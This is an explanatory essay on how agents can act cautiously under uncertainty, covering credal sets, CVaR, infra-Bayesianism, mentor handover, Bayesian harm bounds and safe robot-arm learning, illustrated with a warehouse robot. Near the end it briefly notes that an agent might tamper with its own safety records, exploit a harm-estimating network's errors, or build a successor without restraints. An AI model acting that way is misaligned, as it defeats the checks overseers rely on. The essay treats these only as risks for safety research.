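The warehouse robot gains 1 by crossing a dry patch, loses 99 on average by crossing a wet one, and gets 0 from the detour. Give it a moisture sensor that is always right, and let each reading cost 0.2 in lost time. If the chance of water is p, the robot with a reading crosses when the patch is dry and goes round when it is wet, which earns 1 − p before it pays for the reading. Without one, it earns 1 − 100p by crossing or 0 by going round. The reading is therefore worth

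$$(1 - p) - \max(0,\; 1 - 100p)$$

The value of a sensor reading is 99p when p is below the robot's 1% threshold and 1 − p when p is above it, so a reading is most useful at the threshold, where the two routes are equally good. If using the sensor carries a penalty of 0.2, the robot should use it whenever p is between about 0.2% and 80%.

A reading from a less reliable sensor can be worth nothing. Suppose the sensor correctly identifies 95% of wet floors and 95% of dry ones. When the chance of water is 10%, a reading of "dry" lowers it to 0.6%, so the robot crosses, and the reading is worth 0.36. If a strong reflection has already raised the chance to 31%, a reading of "dry" lowers it only to 2.3%, which is still too high for the robot to cross. The robot will go round whatever the sensor shows, so it has no reason to take the reading.

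A result is worth more when it will guide many later choices. The robot that abandoned an unfamiliar route after one failure did not account for this.

The calculation uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be false, so the agents that most need a check may be too confident to make one. A robot that puts the chance of water at 0.1% values a perfect reading at only 0.099 and doesn't take it. If the true chance is 5%, the robot loses 4 per crossing on average, whereas testing first would have earned it 0.75.

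### Choosing for the worst plausible model

Instead of trusting one estimate, an agent can keep a credal set of distributions that the evidence hasn't ruled out. A common rule, called Γ-maximin, gives each action the lowest expected payoff it has under any distribution in the set and picks the action for which this is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_q[u(a)]$$

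Here 𝒬 is the credal set and u(a) is the payoff from action a.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build such sets from likelihoods, keeping every distribution that makes the data at least α times as probable as the best-fitting one does. With α at 5%, a robot that has seen 1 wet morning in 200 has to consider chances of water up to about 2.8%. Its worst-case payoff from crossing is −1.8, so it takes the detour. A robot that has seen 100 wet mornings in 20,000 has the same best estimate, 0.5%, but its set extends only to about 0.63%. Its worst-case payoff from crossing is +0.4, so it crosses.

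A smaller α makes the agent more cautious. When α is 100%, the set contains only the single best estimate. As α approaches zero, the set grows to include every distribution, and the agent judges each action by its worst conceivable outcome.

Risk aversion is a different kind of caution, which guards against bad luck that the agent already understands. One measure of it, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Suppose a robot knows that the chance of water is exactly 0.5%, and that every wet crossing loses 99 while every dry one earns 1. The worst 5% of crossings then average −9, so a robot that maximises CVaR takes the detour, although crossing would earn it 0.5 on average. But if the robot wrongly estimates the chance of water at zero, every crossing appears to earn 1, so it crosses.

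Löhr and colleagues tested this weakness in a small simulated driving task. A short route to the target crosses three hazard cells. It pays more on average than a safe detour, but the car crashes on about 27% of drives. The agents planned from a fixed set of data with plenty of observations of ordinary cells and only a few of each hazard cell. The researchers compared three agents:

- An agent that maximised average reward under its best estimates always took the short route.
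- An agent that maximised CVaR under the same estimates also took it while the data contained too few observations of the hazard.
- An agent that applied the CVaR rule to the worst case in its credal set never crashed, however few observations it had.

If the three hazard cells are alike, each causes a crash about 10% of the time. Five observations of such a cell will include no crash 59% of the time, and the estimated risk is then zero. The credal agent treats five crash-free observations as only weak evidence that the cell is safe.

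The credal agent achieves its perfect safety record by giving up the short route, which has a higher average reward. It does this even when it has enough data to know the risk, because the short route is too risky under its CVaR rule. Löhr and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their sets. In their image classifiers, the width of a set depends on how many training images the network treats as similar to the new one, so oil that looks like a dry floor would still get a narrow set.

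Caution can also keep an agent from resolving the uncertainty that made it cautious, because driving over a cell may be the only way to learn whether it is dangerous. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) addresses this trade-off with an agent that updates its beliefs about the environment as it explores. The agent accepts a limited risk in order to learn, and uses its beliefs to keep safety violations within bounds throughout training.

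### Caution that shrinks with uncertainty

An agent could become less cautious as it learns, as Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) propose in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*. Their agent assigns a probability to each type on a list of possible environments. It plans for the worst case within a certain distance of its average prediction. That distance is proportional to the entropy of its beliefs, so it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of one type.

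They measure distance by how far probability has to move between outcomes, so the agent can consider an accident to which its average prediction gives no probability. KL divergence excludes such an accident because the divergence becomes infinite. In an example with an unpredicted catastrophe, the average prediction gave a value of +57.5. The worst case within a fixed KL divergence of that prediction was −3.4, while the worst case within the same numerical distance on their measure was −345.

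In the main example, an agent has to cross a bridge. It loses 1 point for sprinting, 20 for crawling and 1,000 for falling, and gains 100 for reaching the far side. Crawling always succeeds, while sprinting succeeds in benign conditions and leads to a fall in adversarial ones. The agent crawls until it is about 98.3% sure that conditions are benign, and then sprints.

This example doesn't show that the extra caution changes anything. If b is the probability of benign conditions, an ordinary agent expects

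$$b(100 - 1) + (1 - b)(-1000 - 1) = 1100b - 1001$$

from sprinting and 80 from crawling. It switches when b exceeds 1081/1100, which is the same 98.3%. The rule assumes that crawling might also end in a fall, which neither type of environment allows, so it penalises both actions equally and the penalties cancel. If the penalty applied only to sprinting, the agent would wait until it was about 99.8% sure.

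Ganguly and Křetínský prove that their agent's value lies between that of a permanently cautious agent and the average value it could achieve if it knew the type. The agent's value approaches the best value for the true type if it keeps meeting situations that distinguish the types. They haven't yet tested the method on a large task. The proof also assumes that the true type is on the agent's list, and a learner whose list omits the truth can become almost certain of a false hypothesis. The entropy of the agent's beliefs would then be close to zero, so it would abandon its caution while it was wrong.

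### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research programme on AI alignment, drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the whole world correctly. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then plans for the worst case among the remaining possibilities.

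For example, the warehouse robot might adopt the hypothesis that matte floors are unsafe on at most 0.5% of mornings, with no claim about shiny floors. The robot's worst-case payoff is then +0.5 for crossing a matte patch and −99 for crossing a shiny one, so it goes round anything shiny. If leaked oil is shiny, the hypothesis remains true after a leak, and the robot avoids the oil even though it has no concept of oil.

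A betting example shows how this can protect an agent from a clever opponent. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor who knows the answers, and can foresee how Bob would bet on each question, chooses which one to ask. Bob wins 1.10 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. He gives himself a 50% chance on either question, so he expects to gain 0.05 and accepts. But the predictor asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so his average result is

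$$0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475$$

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and make no claim about how the predictor chooses questions. Betting then has a negative worst case and refusing has a value of zero, so the agent refuses. Bob could also have refused if he had considered that the choice of question might depend on his bets, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to think of that possibility.

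The protection fails if the partial description is false, for instance if the oil leaves the floor looking matte. The theory also doesn't solve the problem of the two levers, because both have the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Infra-Bayesianism is still mainly a mathematical theory, so engineers can't readily install it in a robot.

### Handing over to a mentor

A mentor is a trusted person or policy that an agent can hand decisions to. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that evaluates its plans pessimistically over a range of world models and sometimes lets a mentor act. If a mentor has never caused a particular kind of event, the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause it. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, the proof shows that the agent eventually performs about as well as its one mentor, but not how long this takes.

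Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. They measure success by the product of the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They proved that, in general, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the rate of asking can fall towards zero while the agent comes to do almost as well as the mentor. An oily floor that resembles a dry one would break the second condition, because a robot would apply advice that doesn't fit.

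Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent is a variant of AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it considers it possible that they could fall to −L, where L is a large number. Once it has become used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most

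$$1 - (L + 1)\,q$$

When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this.

New events cause such suspicions because the agent's hypotheses include worlds that behave normally until a certain event happens and give a reward of −L from then on. These worlds are as hard to refute as the feared environment in a dogmatic prior, but here this difficulty is useful because it makes the agent hand over control instead of acting in a situation it doesn't understand.

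The safety guarantee covers any event that a program can recognise from the agent's record of actions and observations. If the shortest such program has K bits, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K + C}$$

where C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L required, so the protection works best for events with simple descriptions. Harm that leaves no trace in the agent's record falls outside it.

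The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times so that it can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which the agent does clearly worse than its best mentor falls towards zero, shrinking roughly tenfold with every thousandfold increase in steps. The share of time that mentors are in control also falls towards zero, but very slowly. With the settings in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of starting a session with a mentor at its millionth step, and each session lasts about 230 steps. Mentors are therefore in control about 70% of the time. At the trillionth step, they are still in control about 4% of the time. Other settings might work better in practice, but the proof doesn't cover a mentor who is only rarely available.

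A mentor only needs to know one safe action. For example, a worker who can't tell whether a patch is oil or water can still take the robot round it. In an earlier scheme by William Saunders and others (2018), a person had to recognise and block every catastrophic action until an AI overseer trained on those decisions could take over.

But the guarantee only excludes events that no mentor causes, so a mentor who makes mistakes weakens it. If a worker regularly drives over wet floors, the robot may learn to do so too. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that a mentor may take over in a situation the mentor would never have got into. Nobody has shown that a mentor who is safe when acting alone stays safe in such situations.

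The guarantee applies to beneficial new events as well as harmful ones, so the agent won't attempt an achievement that is simple to describe but beyond the mentors. No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen haven't tested an approximation. They also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks the same restraints and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

### A bound on the probability of harm

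In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a separate check that estimates how dangerous an action could be and blocks it if the estimate is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote can overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's.

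Listening to every conceivable theory would block everything, so they drop the implausible ones. They rank theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The highest estimate of harm among the theories they keep is the bound. Suppose the robot has four theories about a patch of floor:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the running total | Chance of harm from crossing |
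|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.9% | 0.9% | 30% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

With α at 0.4%, the check keeps A, B and C, so the bound is 30%, but the probability-weighted average chance of harm is about 0.5%. A 1% limit would therefore let the robot cross if applied to the average, but stop it if applied to the bound.

The bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory had a prior of 10%, α would have to be below 0.5% for 95% confidence. In a realistic class with very many theories, the true one might have a very small prior. The check would then have to keep almost every theory, including some that predict that harmless actions will lead to disaster. If the true theory isn't in the class, the guarantee doesn't apply.

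Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent had 1,024 theories about which arms pay well, and each episode lasted up to 25 rounds. With α close to zero, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as a check based on the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The bound can therefore make an agent safer, but in this experiment it did so mostly by rejecting more actions.

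A limit on each action also doesn't keep the total risk low. Even a check that knew the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was 10%. If all 25 actions carried that risk, the chance of an explosion would be

$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%$$

The bound offers some protection against an agent that tampers with its own safety records. While the records are accurate, a theory about when harm happens and a theory about when the system records harm make the same predictions. Evidence can't favour either, so with a small enough α the check will probably keep both. If tampering is harmful according to the theory about real harm, the check can block the first attempt.

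Excessive caution remains an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless actions. They also note that in practice a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Learning when to be cautious

In the methods above, a designer usually specifies the safe fallback. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could discover one for itself. Their agent saw handwritten digits and earned a reward of 1 for choosing the right digit and 0 for a wrong one. An eleventh action, which the researchers thought of as asking for help, always earned 0.25. They didn't tell the agent that this action was special. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters, which it had never seen.

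An agent that maximised its predicted reward asked for help with less than 2% of the clothing pictures. The cautious agent used an ensemble of neural networks that each predicted the reward. It repeatedly drew 20 of them, found the one that predicted the lowest reward for its current policy, and improved the policy according to that network's predictions. When it had to find one policy for the whole collection of clothing pictures, it asked for help with 29% of them. When it considered each picture separately, so that the worst network could differ from picture to picture, it asked for help with 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. It still recognised at least 96.9% of familiar digits and asked for help with fewer than 2% of them.

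A pessimistic rule can make an agent cautious only if the agent has had enough experience to learn which action is safe. In a version of the experiment with noisy rewards, an agent trained on 1% of the digits didn't become more cautious when the researchers made its rule more pessimistic, because it hadn't learned that the eleventh action gave a reliable reward. An agent trained on 10% of the digits did become more cautious.

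In a simulated driving task, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training and then turned up on the road itself. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks predicted that a collision on the road would lower the reward as much as one beside it. The method depends on the networks disagreeing in this way. In another task, the letters that the agent didn't ask about tended to resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". The method also assumes that the agent knows what its actions lead to and is uncertain only about the rewards.

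### Combining risk and uncertainty in real robots

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested a cautious rule on a physical robot arm while it was still learning. Before each action, a network estimates both the chance of a safety violation and how well its training data support that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm to a safer position. Engineers had trained that policy beforehand on human demonstrations, so the arm didn't have to get into danger to learn how to recover.

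The arm learned to plug in a USB connector without touching protected parts of a circuit board or pressing too hard. Two simulated tasks involved pulling a block from a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg. The table gives the final success rate and the average number of unsafe events during training.

| When the recovery policy takes over | Block | Nut | USB connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67%, 270 events | 52%, 450 events | 71%, 56 events |
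| When predicted risk is high | 77%, 234 events | 63%, 360 events | 66%, 32 events |
| When risk or uncertainty is high | 81%, 154 events | 67%, 310 events | 83%, 15 events |

Across the three tasks, the rule that combined predicted risk and uncertainty led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. An action can have a low predicted risk only because the network wasn't trained on anything like it, and a rule based on uncertainty alone can allow an action that the network confidently predicts is dangerous.

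The arm with the combined rule had the fewest unsafe events and the highest final success rate, which is evidence against the objection that caution prevents learning. In one representative training run, the recovery policy took over less often as the arm improved. Here the safe fallback returned the arm to a position from which it could try again.

The USB results come from three three-hour training sessions per method, and each session with the combined rule still had about 15 unsafe events. The detector caught 82% of unsafe runs in the familiar USB set-up but only 57% after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu do not claim to guarantee against violations, because both the detector and the recovery policy learned from limited data.
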